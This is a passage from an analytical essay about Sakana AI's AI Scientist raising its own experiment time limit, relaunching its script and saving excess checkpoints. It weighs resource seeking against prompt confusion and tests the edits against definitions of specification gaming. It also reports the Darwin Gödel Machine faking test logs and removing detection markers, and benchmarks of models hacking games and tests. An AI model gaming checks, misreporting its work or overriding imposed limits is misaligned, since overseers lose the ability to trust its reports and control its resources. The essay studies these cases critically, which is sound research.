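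The hardest premise to establish is that the program took more of a resource because the resource was useful. Heavy use of a resource is evidence of seeking only if the resource's usefulness helps explain the behavior. A program with a memory leak, a common bug, uses more and more memory the longer it runs, but nobody concludes that it is seeking memory.

For the time-limit edit, there is some evidence that the model treated extra time as a means to an end, since its written plan presented a higher limit as a way to deal with the time-out. But fixing one slow script is very different from a general tendency to seek running time because it helps with nearly everything.

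An experiment could help show whether the model sought extra time because it was useful or had simply picked up a common programming fix. Researchers could give the model scripts that time out, some because they are slow and others because they contain an infinite loop. Extra time helps only with the slow ones. If the model sought time for its usefulness and could tell the scripts apart, it would mostly raise the limit for the slow ones, whereas if it had only picked up a common fix, it might raise the limit about equally often for both. The developers report no test of this kind.

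Whether the edits were an early sign of resource seeking depends partly on how much the model understood. Anders Sandberg, who has written with Bostrom, raised this point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, asking how well the system scored on situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its situation. Someone replying to the post said that the models involved were generally bad at this. The wrong processor name in the diffusion paper also suggests that the model knew little about the machine it was using.

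The quality of the AI Scientist's research doesn't suggest a far-sighted planner either. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* reports that experts found its papers trivial, poorly reasoned and sometimes partly invented. This makes it less likely that all three behaviors belonged to one plan. It doesn't rule out resource seeking in the time-limit case, because even a weak researcher can see that a longer limit gives a slow experiment more time.

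The pattern across the three also looks stronger than it is, because people are more likely to notice some faults than others. Someone has to deal with a script that fills a disk or keeps starting new processes, while a script that trains a network for too few steps just produces a disappointing result, which people rarely report. The developers tested 515 ideas and described a handful of surprises. Such a list would probably include more cases of overuse than underuse even if the model were equally likely to use too much or too little of a resource.

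Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much a single time-limit edit should change someone's mind:

odds after the edit = odds before × P(edit | resource seeking) / P(edit | ordinary repair)

As an invented example, a resource-seeking system might raise the limit after 60% of time-outs, and a system making ordinary repairs after 20%. One edit would then triple the odds that the system was seeking resources, raising an initial estimate of 1% to about 3%. Several edits could be stronger evidence if they were independent of each other, but their weight would still depend on the unpublished number of time-outs.

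### The dispute over the checkpoints

The sharpest reply was about the checkpoints. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist commented under Mowshowitz's post that the AI had just been "dumb" and had wasted time and storage for no good reason. He thought this was obviously not the kind of extra resource use that instrumental convergence is about, and was surprised that anyone needed to point it out.

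Omohundro's argument supports this reply. In his abstract, Omohundro (2008) lists a drive to use resources efficiently alongside the drive to acquire them. Both follow from the same reasoning, since a system that needs storage for its goal has a reason to acquire it and a reason not to fill it with useless files. Nearly a terabyte of checkpoints with no known purpose is therefore slight evidence against the idea that the program was pursuing resources intelligently.

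Mowshowitz's wording does not distinguish between acquiring a resource and using it up. Acquiring storage would mean gaining access to more space for later use, but the checkpoint run left less free space than before. The waiting copies of the script would likewise have used up memory.

A defender of this view could answer that the checkpoints might have had a scientific use that nobody recorded. Storage would then have been a means to finishing the paper, but only as it is for any program that saves its results. If that counts as resource seeking, nearly all software seeks resources, and the view no longer identifies anything worrying.

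### Unsafe without understanding

Another commenter under the post also thought the model had misunderstood its task, but drew a less reassuring conclusion. This person wrote that, in some sense, it does not matter whether an AI breaks out of its constraints because it fully understands the situation or because it just sees a barrier between itself and a "green checkmark", the sign that a test has passed. The commenter considered the resulting behavior misaligned either way.

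The counter-reply is right about the immediate harm, which, like the developers' concern about limits, does not depend on the program's motive. But the motive matters for predicting what later systems will do. If the edits came from confusion, clearer instructions and more capable models should make them rarer. If they came from resource seeking, that behavior would probably become more common and harder to detect as models got better at planning, and clearer instructions might not stop it. The counter-reply therefore keeps the safety concern but drops the claim that the edits are evidence for instrumental convergence. The commenter more or less accepted this, calling the behavior concerning but doubting that it was a "knock-down" case of instrumental convergence in the real world.

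Mowshowitz also quotes the AI safety researcher known as Davidad, who recalled a prediction by fellow researcher Nate Soares that agents under time pressure would learn to manage their memory better, and through this would learn about resources, then power seeking, and finally deception. Davidad found it somewhat reassuring that an agent that skipped straight to deception would be easier to spot, though he added that this was only because it lacked skill.

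The AI Scientist fits this path poorly. Each step involves learning, but the language model apparently did not change during the runs. The published edits also show no sign of deception.

### How the press carried the story

Many readers learned of the edits from a report on the technology site Ars Technica. The report's opening paragraph exists in two versions. On August 14, 2024, the day after the announcement, a reader submitted the report to the technology news discussion site Slashdot. Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* (2024) quotes Ars Technica as reporting that the system "began unexpectedly modifying its own code".

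NISO, an American standards organization for libraries and publishers, quoted the same paragraph later that month in *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024). In its version, the system "began unexpectedly attempting to modify its own experiment code", and the rest of the paragraph is the same. Ars Technica probably revised the sentence after publication. Neither Slashdot nor NISO mentions a correction note, so the two quotations don't show when the editors made the change or whether they told readers.

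Both changes made the sentence more accurate. Nobody has shown that the longer limit took effect, hence "attempting", and "experiment code" refers to the file the developers had asked the model to edit.

The developers were partly responsible for the original wording. In their announcement, Lu and colleagues described the AI Scientist "modifying and launching its own execution script", which sounds like a change to the program that runs the experiments. They also wrote that it "tried to modify its own code". Ars Technica quoted the second phrase in full later in its article, but the first version of its opening left out "tried".

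Talk Android's retelling, *AI stuns researchers by rewriting its own code to overcome limitations*, was even less careful. It called the episode an "unprecedented development" and described the system as "actively modifying its own underlying code". It said the system was "attempting" to get around its limits, but presented the change to the code as having happened.

| Account | Wording | Attempted or done? | Which code? |
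|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, as quoted on Slashdot | "tried to modify its own code" | Attempted | Unclear |
| Ars Technica, as quoted on Slashdot | "modifying its own code" | Done | Unclear |
| Ars Technica, as quoted by NISO | "attempting to modify its own experiment code" | Attempted | The experiment |
| Talk Android | "actively modifying its own underlying code" | Done | Apparently the AI Scientist itself |

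The last version makes the episode sound much closer to Omohundro's predictions, in which a system changes its own software to serve its goal better. The developers have not documented any change to the harness or the language model.

In a passage that Slashdot quotes, Ars Technica drew the more modest lesson that an AI model can be dangerous without being self-aware if people let it write and run code unsupervised. Many Slashdot readers were unimpressed. One joked that people used to call infinite recursion a bug and now call it AGI, or artificial general intelligence. Another called the coverage clickbait, saying that Sakana AI had never described the behavior as unexpected, although the announcement had promised "interesting and unexpected things".

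### What other commentators stressed

Sandberg was more interested in the trade-off between safety and capability. He accepted that researchers might take small risks to explore what a system could do, but worried that they would get used to taking them and make unsafe settings the default until a serious disaster happened. He compared this to computer security, where engineers built for capability first and later found it very hard to add protection. The misbehavior also reminded him of EURISKO, a program from the late 1970s, and of how hard it is to keep self-modifying systems stable. The comparison to EURISKO is loose, because the AI Scientist was editing an experiment, not itself.

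Commenters on Mowshowitz's post argued about who checks such claims. One complained that people pessimistic about AI rarely fact-check arguments for pessimism. Another replied that he had started writing his own correction but stopped when he saw that nostalgebraist had already made the right points.

In *Import AI 383*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark briefly quoted the developers on the time limit under the label "Weird safety stuff" but left out the self-relaunch and the checkpoints (Clark, 2024). He was more interested in the prospect of automated science. Although he thought the AI Scientist's papers were of dubious quality, he predicted that by the summer of 2026 an AI system would have produced, from start to finish, at least one genuinely interesting research paper.

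## The view that it was ordinary coding error under an unclear prompt

nostalgebraist's remark about the checkpoints came at the end of a longer comment under *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*. He had compared the two screenshots with the released code and found nothing alarming in either edit. In his view, the model changed a number in a file that the developers had asked it to edit, broke no rule that anyone had given it, and relaunched the script because it misread a confusing instruction.

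### Which timer the model changed

The code in the first screenshot calls `time.time()`, which returns the current time in seconds, and compares the result with a variable named `og_t0`, presumably the original starting time, to measure how long the program has run. nostalgebraist found the same variable in the lines that time the run in the released `experiment.py` templates. The released harness also limits experiments, but its code for this is in `perform_experiments.py` and "looks nothing like" the code in the screenshot.

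He concluded that the model was changing a limit inside the experiment, at the same level as the network's training. Other evidence supports him. The model's plan names `experiment.py` as the file to modify, and Lu and colleagues write that the relaunch code was also "in the experiment file". Their language modelling template saves its running time along with its scores, so it is ordinary for a script to record when it started. If the "execution script" in Lu and colleagues' announcement means the harness, neither screenshot shows the model changing it.

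But the released templates only measure time and don't stop at a limit, so the limit in the screenshot must have come from somewhere else. nostalgebraist suggested that an earlier version of a template contained one.

The model might also have written the limit itself in an earlier edit. Its plan offered "a mechanism to handle timeouts" as an alternative to a higher limit, and a check on elapsed time is one such mechanism. Perhaps the model copied the figure of 7,200 seconds from one error message into its own check, then doubled it after the next error. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the model overrode its own number rather than one the developers had put in the file.

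### Whether the edit could have bought time

If the harness sent the message "Run 2 timed out after 7200 seconds", then the harness was also timing the run, and editing the script's timer could not have given the experiment more time.

The message more likely came from the harness than from the script. Lu and colleagues list the experiment timeout of 7,200 seconds in their settings next to the maximum numbers of experiments and attempts, which only a supervising program could count, and they list a separate limit of 600 seconds for plotting. The message also identifies the run by number, while the script receives only the name of its output folder. This evidence is not conclusive, because the settings are those of the final experiments and the screenshot may be older. The script could also have taken the number from the folder's name and printed the message itself.

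The following sketch shows what happens when both programs keep time.

```
# Illustration, not the code in the screenshot

perform_experiments.py
    start experiment.py
    stop it if it is still running after 7200 seconds

experiment.py
    og_t0 = time.time()
    repeat:
        train for one step
        if time.time() - og_t0 > 7200:     # the edit makes this 14400
            stop
```

Let *S* be the script's limit, *H* the harness's limit and *d* the short delay between the launch and the moment the script notes its starting time. An experiment that has not finished stops after

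*L* = min(*S* + *d*, *H*)

seconds on the harness's clock. Suppose both limits are 7,200 seconds and the delay is 10. Before the edit, *L* is the smaller of 7,210 and 7,200, so the harness stops the experiment after 7,200 seconds. After the edit, *L* is the smaller of 14,410 and 7,200, which is still 7,200.

The table applies this to an experiment that needs three hours, ignoring the short delay.

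| Who keeps time | Real limit before the edit | Real limit after the edit | Three-hour experiment after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the script | 2 hours | 4 hours | Finishes |
| The script and the harness | 2 hours | 2 hours | Times out again |

With a timer in the harness, the edit would have used up one of the few attempts allowed for the experiment, and up to two more hours of computing, and produced the same error. The developers said in their announcement that the system was trying to increase its chance of success, but this edit would have lowered it. A program that understood its situation and wanted more time would have had no reason to make this edit.

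The self-relaunch was better suited to escaping such a timer, since copies of a script can keep running after the harness stops the original. But the model's explanation for that edit did not mention time.

If the script alone enforced the time limit, the edit was competent code that did what the plan described, and "coding error" would be the wrong name for it. Any mistake would lie in the model's idea of what the developers wanted, which they had apparently not told it.

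nostalgebraist asked about the mismatch in an issue on GitHub. The developers do not appear to have answered publicly, and their 2026 statement does not say which timer the model changed.

### What the prompt said

An appendix to Lu and colleagues' paper contains the prompt that started the experiments. The prompt gives the title of the idea, a description of the proposed experiment, and the fixed number of runs the model is allowed. The model has to list the experiments it plans, such as testing one value of a setting in each run. The baseline scores follow, with a note that the model does not need to rerun the baseline.

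The disputed passage comes next and reads "After you complete each change, we will run the command", followed by the command and an output folder numbered for the run. The next line, in capitals, begins "YOUR PROPOSED CHANGE MUST USE THIS COMMAND FORMAT" and forbids extra arguments. The prompt ends with an invitation to go on to the next item on the model's list.

The prompt gave the number of runs but not the two-hour limit on each. The model could have learned how long a run might last only from an error message or a timer in the script. nostalgebraist found no mention of the limit in any released prompt or code comment, and no explanation that the experiment script was separate from the program running it.

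The prompts in the appendix are consistent with nostalgebraist's account but don't fully confirm it. Lu and colleagues describe these prompts as representative and refer readers to the code for the full list. Aider also adds its own instructions, and nostalgebraist was not sure he had found them all.

He described the difference as one between a rule of the game and a move within it. If the number of training steps, the size of the network and the time limit were all in `experiment.py`, the model was free to rewrite any of them. As far as the released material shows, nothing marked the time limit as special. A human assistant might have guessed that a two-hour limit was there to ration expensive processors, but the model had little basis for such a guess.

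Nostalgebraist attributes the self-relaunch to a simple misreading by the model. The developers meant that an outside program would run the command and that the edited script still had to accept it in that form. He thinks the model took the passage to mean that its change should make the command run. The line in capitals encourages this reading, because to "use" a command normally means to issue it. The reading also fits the reason the model gave, which was to start the next experiment automatically.

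The plotting prompt offers a rough comparison. In it, the developers wrote that they "will be running" the plotting program, but they did not add that the model's change must use the command. They report no case of a plotting program that relaunched itself. This suggests that the line in capitals caused the trouble, but the evidence is weak because each idea had up to five rounds of experiments and only one plotting stage, at the end.

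An unclear prompt cannot be the whole explanation. In the reported tests, 515 ideas reached the experiment phase, presumably all with much the same instructions, and the developers describe only one self-relaunch. The models must have followed the unclear passage correctly nearly every time. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a sound edit hundreds of times and a bad one once. The ambiguity would explain why the bad edit was a self-relaunch.

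Lu and colleagues give a clearer example of a prompt causing the system to go wrong. An early version of their writing prompt required every paper to include confidence intervals and ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see how much each one matters. When the system had not run the necessary experiments, it sometimes invented an entire table of results. An invented table would look like fraud in a human researcher, but the developers say they solved the problem by instructing the system to include only results it had directly observed.

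The same remedy could test nostalgebraist's view of the edits. A clearer prompt might read:

```
A separate program will start each run. Do not start runs yourself.
It will stop any run after two hours, and you may not change this limit.
If a run times out, make the experiment smaller or faster.
```

Researchers could give the old and new prompts to the same model, with the same slow scripts, and count how often it tried to raise the limit. If the edits almost disappeared with the new prompt, missing information would explain most of them. If they continued at a similar rate, the model would be disregarding an explicit instruction, which is much harder to call an ordinary error. The developers report no such comparison.

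### The junior engineer

nostalgebraist was replying to the commenter who thought the behavior misaligned even if the model had misunderstood its task. This person had copied out the model's explanations from the screenshots and saw no deception in them. The explanations brought to mind junior engineers who "do silly things" to fix failing unit tests. A unit test is a small program that checks whether one piece of code works. When a test fails, an inexperienced engineer may raise its time limit or change what it checks, and the test then passes although the code may be no better.

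Commenters who hold this view usually attribute the edits to misunderstanding. They compare the model to an engineer who thinks the goal is to make a test pass, when the goal is to show that the code is correct. On this reading, the AI Scientist's model had a shallow grasp of its task and responded to the immediate problem with the first fix it produced.

Jimmy Koppel reached a similar conclusion from the way Aider works. Aider shows a language model an error and asks for a fix, so he saw nothing surprising in a fix aimed at the time-out. He thought the developers gave the system too much credit for cleverness. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called Koppel the only person he could find who had looked into the episode in depth. Alexander also described a circulating story in which the program could not write a good paper in the time allowed and hacked itself to remove the limit. In fact,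 the limit applied to single experiments, and the writing came later.

The developers saw attempts to extend the limit in several cases, which suggests a regular response to one kind of message rather than a random slip. Koppel's point can explain that regularity. In everyday programming, many time limits exist only to catch a program that has stopped responding, such as one waiting on a website that never answers. If such a limit is too short for legitimate work, raising it is the correct fix. A model trained on large amounts of code has presumably seen that fix many times, and may have applied it where the limit had another purpose.

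The comparison with a junior engineer offers limited reassurance because the AI Scientist lacked similar safeguards. In many companies, a colleague reviews an engineer's change before anyone relies on it. An engineer can also ask why a limit exists, and is unlikely to make the same change again after one correction. The AI Scientist's harness ran each edit without human review, the model had nobody to ask, and a bad repair for one idea apparently had no effect on how it handled the next. An innocent mistake could therefore recur in run after run.

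### How often the code simply failed

Ordinary error is a more plausible explanation because the system made so many errors. In the developers' tests, 198 of the 515 ideas never completed the experiment phase. If each failed idea used up four attempts at one experiment, those ideas alone produced at least 792 failed runs. Ideas that eventually succeeded would have added more, so the four kinds of unexpected behavior are a small selection from many failures.

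Adding up the three templates gives these totals for each language model:

| Model | Ideas that passed the novelty check | Completed the experiment phase | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder | 125 | 93 | 74% |
| Llama-3.1 405b | 108 | 72 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 146 | 83 | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 136 | 69 | 51% |

Surprisingly, the two models whose papers the developers rated highest, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o, completed the smallest shares of their ideas. They may have proposed harder experiments. Each model also judged the novelty of its own ideas, so the four were attempting different work. A model that wrote good papers could still fail often at the code, so knowing which one made the disputed edits would help less in judging how likely a blunder was than one might expect.

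Some mistakes caused no error message. In the diffusion paper with two network branches, the model added a layer to expand the input from two numbers to four, then used only the first two, so the expansion had no real effect. The self-relaunch could not serve its stated purpose either.

Outside researchers found similar problems. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *An Evaluation of Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the system with GPT-4o on their own template, which trained a simple program to recommend films. They supplied two ideas and the system generated ten more. Five of the twelve failed because of coding errors that the system never resolved, and it often cycled through flawed versions of the same code.

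That is a failure rate of 42%, compared with 38% in the developers' tests as a whole and 49% for GPT-4o in those tests. Twelve ideas are too few for a precise estimate, and a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 72%. Beel and colleagues also note that they used only one dataset and one field of research.

In one of the experiments that did run, the system planned to compare four values of a setting, 2, 3, 4 and 5, but mistakenly left it at 2. The length of the script did not change after the first round of edits. A script that relaunched itself would likewise have repeated one experiment when the plan called for the next.

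Beel and colleagues also fault the system for not rerunning the baseline in this experiment, which made the new method look better than it could have been. The developers' instructions may be partly to blame, since their standard prompt includes a note that the model need not rerun it.

Beel and colleagues describe no attempt to raise the time limit and no self-relaunch in their experiments. This is weak evidence about either behavior. Training took about two minutes in the one case for which they give a time, so a two-hour limit would hardly ever have mattered. If self-relaunches are as rare as the developers' report suggests, one would be unlikely to appear among twelve ideas.

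The failure rates make confusion a reasonable default explanation for the self-relaunch and the constant checkpoints, both of which were useless for the task as far as anyone knows. They are weaker evidence about the time-limit edit. A model can be bad at programming and still raise a limit for the stated reason, that the experiment ran out of time, so the edit could reflect both clumsiness and an attempt to get more time.

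### The missing version of the code

nostalgebraist worked from the released code, and he was open about the problem this creates. His finding that no prompt or comment protected the limit is about a program that may differ from the one that made the edit.

The earlier script could have contained a comment beside the timer with an instruction not to change it. nostalgebraist accepted that there was no way to know, but replied that even then the model would have been changing part of its experiment, not its own execution script. He is right about where the limit was, but that doesn't settle whether the model was allowed to change it, because an explicit comment would have made the limit a rule in whichever file it appeared.

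The instructions behind the edits may have differed from the released ones, since the developers are known to have revised at least their writing prompt during the project. If the earlier instructions were even less clear, that could support the view that the edits were ordinary coding errors.

Two of his other statements are too strong. He wrote that there was no sandbox, but the developers' accounts conflict on this. He also understood the released code to prevent the AI Scientist from modifying the harness. That seems correct for edits made through Aider, but a script might have been able to modify the harness once it was running.

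The copy of `experiment.py` from just before the time-limit edit could settle much of this, because it would show whether the script already contained a limit and whether a comment protected it. Comparing that copy with the original template would show whether the developers or the model had written any limit. The copy may still exist, since the system saved the files it executed.

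## Whether the edits count as specification gaming

The standard definition of specification gaming comes from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Specification gaming*, they define it as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This definition depends on what the behavior achieves, so an honest mistake can qualify as easily as a clever trick.

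In their opening example, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. The arm turned the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward but left the blocks unstacked.

The definition combines two yes-or-no questions about a behavior *b*. Let *S*(*b*) mean that *b* meets the specification as stated, and *I*(*b*) that it achieves what the designers intended. Gaming is then

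*S*(*b*) and not *I*(*b*)

The other combinations are not gaming, as the table shows.

| | Achieves the intended outcome | Misses the intended outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the specification | Success, sometimes by a surprising route | Specification gaming |
| Does not meet the specification | Good work that earns no credit | Ordinary failure |

A script that crashes before saving any scores is an ordinary failure. Krakovna and colleagues give Move 37 as an example of success by a surprising route. The Go program AlphaGo played it in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move startled human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place such moves on a spectrum with the flipped block and admit they have no objective way to tell the two apart. It would therefore not be unusual if the AI Scientist's edits were a borderline case.

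### Four tests

Applied to the AI Scientist, the definition leads to four questions:

1. Did the developers state an objective?
2. Did the edit advance that objective as stated?
3. Did the edit defeat what the developers intended?
4. Was the limit a fixed part of the task, or was the model free to change it?

The question about the limit arises because Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to cover the environment in which a program learns or works as well as the reward. Designers commonly assume that a program cannot alter its specification, which is true in a sandboxed simulator but not in the real world, where the reward function is code on some computer. A program that can reach that code can change it, which Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering.

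Dharna and colleagues make a related distinction between programs that exploit a score and programs that break the intended limits of their environment. Researchers usually respond to the first by changing what they reward, and to the second by fixing a bug or enforcing a previously unstated rule. But Dharna and colleagues call the boundary fuzzy, because rewards and limits together specify a task. The time-limit edit looks more like a broken limit than an exploited score, since the AI Scientist's model received no score for finishing a run.

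### Whether the model had to know

The definition doesn't require intent or awareness. Krakovna and colleagues include the case of a simulated robot that was learning to walk and instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, even though the robot had no understanding of what walking was for.

Dharna and colleagues make the point explicitly about NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must recover an amulet and return to the surface. In a 2021 competition, researchers trained programs on the game's score because almost no program finishes the game. Many high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. Dharna and colleagues argue that the programs had no information that anyone objected to this and were only maximizing the feedback they received.

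Even if the AI Scientist's model misunderstood its task, its edits could still be specification gaming. An engineer who makes a test pass without fixing the code has satisfied the letter of the assignment but not its purpose, even if the engineer did so out of confusion.

Intent does matter when the behavior fails. Flipping the Lego block counts as specification gaming because it earned the reward. If it had earned nothing, the only reason to connect it with gaming would be a belief that the arm was trying to collect the reward. Calling a failed behavior "attempted gaming" therefore requires evidence of purpose, which successful gaming does not. The time-limit edit may not have worked, so this requirement may apply to it.

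### The time-limit edit

The developers stated an objective, though only in words. The prompt described an idea and a number of runs, and after a time-out the error message narrowed the task to getting the run to finish. Specification gaming doesn't require a numerical reward. Krakovna and colleagues also apply the term to a student who copies another student's homework instead of learning the material.

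Whether the edit advanced the objective depends on which program enforced the time limit. The released code suggests that the harness did. If so, the edit was a failed repair, and calling it attempted gaming would depend on the model's written plan to increase the limit.

The developers wanted the results of a sound experiment, and they wanted each run to take no more than two hours. The edit goes against the second aim but not necessarily the first, because a four-hour run can still produce real scores from a real experiment. The robot arm, by contrast, produced nothing that its designers wanted. The same is true of another well-known case, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Dharna and colleagues quote the program's developers, who found that it circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets, caught fire repeatedly, and scored about 20% more than human players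 without finishing the race.

The developers said they wanted faster code, so it is fair to count the time budget as part of the intended outcome. That makes the edit to the time limit a mild case of specification gaming, because it would have let an experiment run too long but would not have faked its result.

The edits would be more serious if the time limit determined how long the network trained. If the script trains for a fixed number of steps, a higher limit only lets the experiment finish. If it trains until time runs out, a higher limit gives the new method more training than the baseline received. Any improvement in the scores could then come from the extra training alone, so the comparison would not be a valid research result. The screenshot shows a run that ended in a time-out, which fits a fixed number of steps better, but the training code is not visible.

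We also don't know whether the time limit was a fixed part of the task, because that depends on the missing version of the script. A comment there could have made the limit fixed, but if the model had written the timer itself, it was free to change it.

The edit therefore counts as specification gaming if and only if nothing but the script tracked the time and the developers had set the limit as a condition of the task. The published material doesn't show whether either condition was met.

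### The self-relaunch and the checkpoints

The self-relaunch is easier to classify as an ordinary failure, because it achieved neither the stated objective nor the intended outcome. It did not start the next experiment or let the current run finish, and any copies that kept running after the harness recorded a failure would have earned no credit.

The checkpoint case differs because that run may well have succeeded. Saving the network after every update does not stop a script from training it and reporting its scores. But objectionable behavior counts as gaming only if it is what satisfies the specification, and the saved files were apparently just a wasteful side effect. In the fusion experiment, by contrast, a program strained a reactor by using the wrong coils, but those coils did hold the plasma.

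| Test | Time-limit edit | Self-relaunch | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated objective? | Yes, in words | Yes, in words | Yes, in words |
| Advanced it as stated? | Yes if only the script kept time, no if the harness did too | No | No known benefit |
| Defeated the developers' intention? | Their limit on cost, but perhaps not the research | Yes, it stopped the work | It wasted storage, but perhaps did not harm the research |
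| Fixed limit? | Unknown | The harness was meant to start runs, but the prompt was unclear | No storage limit reported |
| Missing fact that matters most | Which program kept time, and what the prompt and script said about the limit | None that would change the answer | Whether the files had a use |
| Specification gaming? | Possibly | No | Probably not |

The developers claim that the system was trying to increase its chance of success. If that is true, it had the purpose that attempted gaming requires, but the only evidence for the claim is the model's plan for the time-limit edit.

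### How Krakovna and her co-authors class the episode

Victoria Krakovna, the first author of the 2020 definition, also co-wrote *AI Finds A Way* with five others. The collection is therefore the closest thing to a judgment from the people who defined the term, though it does not test the edits against the definition.

Dharna and colleagues put the story in their chapter on AI for science rather than the one on exploited scores and broken environments. That may only reflect the subject of the research. Their discussion is less neutral, listing the time-limit edit as an example of how a model can "explicitly lie or cheat to achieve its goals", alongside a case where a model claimed to be blind so that a human worker would solve a visual puzzle for it. Calling the edit cheating implies that it broke a known rule, but neither screenshot contains one.

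Krakovna has also kept a public list of specification gaming examples since 2018, which held around 60 by the time of the 2020 definition. She intended the term for behavior that is clearly a hack, not just a poor solution. By that standard, the self-relaunch and the checkpoints would not belong on her list, and the time-limit edit would belong only if it worked.

### Clearer cases from the same laboratory

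The AI Scientist produced better examples of specification gaming than its famous edits to its time limits. In one, from the language modelling template, later characters leaked into the predictions. The leak improved the stated measure but made the result worthless, and prediction by definition excludes looking ahead. No further facts are needed to classify the leak as specification gaming. Yet Lu and colleagues did not include it among the surprises they described under "Safe Code Execution".

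The invented tables of results are another example. Each appeared to give the paper what the early writing prompt had demanded, but misled anyone who relied on it.

Sakana AI's next case involved both a score and a written rule. *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a 2025 coding program that rewrites its own code, tests each new version on programming problems and builds further versions from an archive of earlier ones. The company developed it with Jeff Clune's laboratory, and Cong Lu also worked on it. The program's score on SWE-bench, the collection of software problems from GitHub, rose from 20% to 50%. This program did modify itself, which some reports wrongly said of the AI Scientist.

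Sakana AI reports that the program sometimes claimed to have run unit tests when it had not. It wrote a false log showing that the tests had passed, then later read that log and treated its changes as sound. The company calls this reward hacking, another name for specification gaming. The label is questionable here because a false log does not make code better at solving benchmark problems. The program seems to have mistakenly relied on its own false log, which is closer to an error.

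The developers then tried to have the program correct this habit itself. They scored it on how rarely it made up tool use, which they detected using special markers in its output, and told it not to remove the markers. In many cases it found real improvements. In some it removed the markers, and one version that did so received a perfect score because the detector could no longer identify made-up tool use. Sakana AI does not report how often either outcome occurred, but says the stored history of every change made the removals easy to find.

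Removing the markers passes all four tests, but it also shows a problem with the definition. The program broke an explicit instruction, so in one sense it did not satisfy the literal specification. For a robot arm trained on a reward, the specification is the reward. A language model receives both written instructions and an automatic check, and it can satisfy the check while violating the instructions. People who call the marker case gaming are in effect treating the check as the specification.

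On that usage, the case for gaming is stronger if the AI Scientist's model was told in a comment not to change the time limit and the longer run succeeded. Without such a comment, the model may not have violated its instructions.

### Language models under test

The AI Scientist's language models received no reward during a run, but later tests show that models can game a specification without one. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues instructed language models to win against a chess program. By default, reasoning models, which work through a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, often interfered with the game instead of playing it, even though they received no reward during the test.

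The older chat models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the four models that Sakana AI used, resorted to such hacks only after Bondarenko and colleagues told them that normal play would not work. By contrast, *Every Model Cheats*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that cheat in computer security tasks, gives a hacking rate of 88% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

This is modest evidence against reading the time-limit edit as a spontaneous search for loopholes. The chess models were told that they could not win by playing normally. A time-out message resembles that only loosely, because it meant that the current script was too slow, and the model was still free to write a faster one.

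*Every Model Cheats* (2026) also cites results from METR, an organization that evaluates the abilities of AI models. In 2025 METR found that leading models hacked their reward in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30% on research engineering tasks. The hacks included changing the code that tested or scored their work. The models also showed awareness that users didn't want this. The definition of specification gaming doesn't require evidence of such awareness, but that evidence makes an innocent misunderstanding much less likely. The AI Scientist's two short screenshots don't provide it.

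The same models look almost honest on one of METR's two sets of tasks and unreliable on the other. Likewise, a count of time-limit edits from one template would not necessarily apply to another.

### What instructions changed in 2026

Several experiments in 2026 tested the effect of instructions, and they bear on the claim that an unclear prompt caused the edits. The closest to the AI Scientist's work is *BAITBENCH* (2026), which gave seven systems machine learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in the data. All seven took shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. The rate was above 50% for five of the systems.

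The type of shortcut mattered as much as the model. Judges found reward hacking in 82.5% of cases where the same entities appeared in the training and test data, 72.5% where the data contained near-duplicates, and 16.3% in a task with no real pattern to find. The first two shortcuts resemble the overlap between training and test data in the paper from version 2 of the AI Scientist. It is hard to tell from the finished script whether such an overlap is gaming or an oversight, and *BAITBENCH* relied on judges to decide.

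Half of the *BAITBENCH* runs included an instruction not to rely on strategies that would fail to generalize. This lowered the rate by 6.21 percentage points (95% interval about 3 to 9.5), or roughly a tenth of the overall rate of 57.1%. However, the instruction was fairly abstract and didn't mention any particular shortcut, whereas a prompt for the AI Scientist could state that the time limit is fixed.

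More direct wording does not end the behavior either. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzles, including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, each with a hidden solution and an exploitable bug. One prompt gave only the rules of the game, another told the model to follow them, and a third explicitly forbade hacking. The prompts also varied in pressure, from simply asking the model to win to threatening to replace it if it lost. Some models hacked the game even when the prompt forbade it.

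*CheatBench* (2026) reports the same pattern for two short additions to a task, one of which was "Don't cheat!": they discouraged cheating without eliminating it. But cheating fell sharply when the researchers reworded a chess prompt. The original prompt asked models to beat the best current chess programs, and the new one asked them to demonstrate their chess ability with other players. The new wording changed what the model could take the objective to be, without prohibiting anything.

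That result is consistent with the view that the AI Scientist's prompt was to blame. Raising the time limit helps if the task is to get a run to finish, but not if the task is to fit an experiment into two hours. A prompt can make clear which task is meant without including a rule against cheating.

Changing the environment may work better than either. *Every Model Cheats* reports that in another benchmark, which tested 13 models on tasks with tools inside a sandbox, hardening the environment reduced exploits by 87.7% in relative terms. The tasks and models differ from those in *BAITBENCH*, so the two reductions are not directly comparable. Still, the result agrees with the case for keeping the AI Scientist's timer where a script can't reach it.

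None of these figures gives the probability that a 2024 model would ignore a stated time limit. The AI Scientist's models were older than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cheated less in *CheatBench* than newer models such as GPT-6 Astra did on the same tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came across fewer of the planted opportunities and made less use of the clues they did find.

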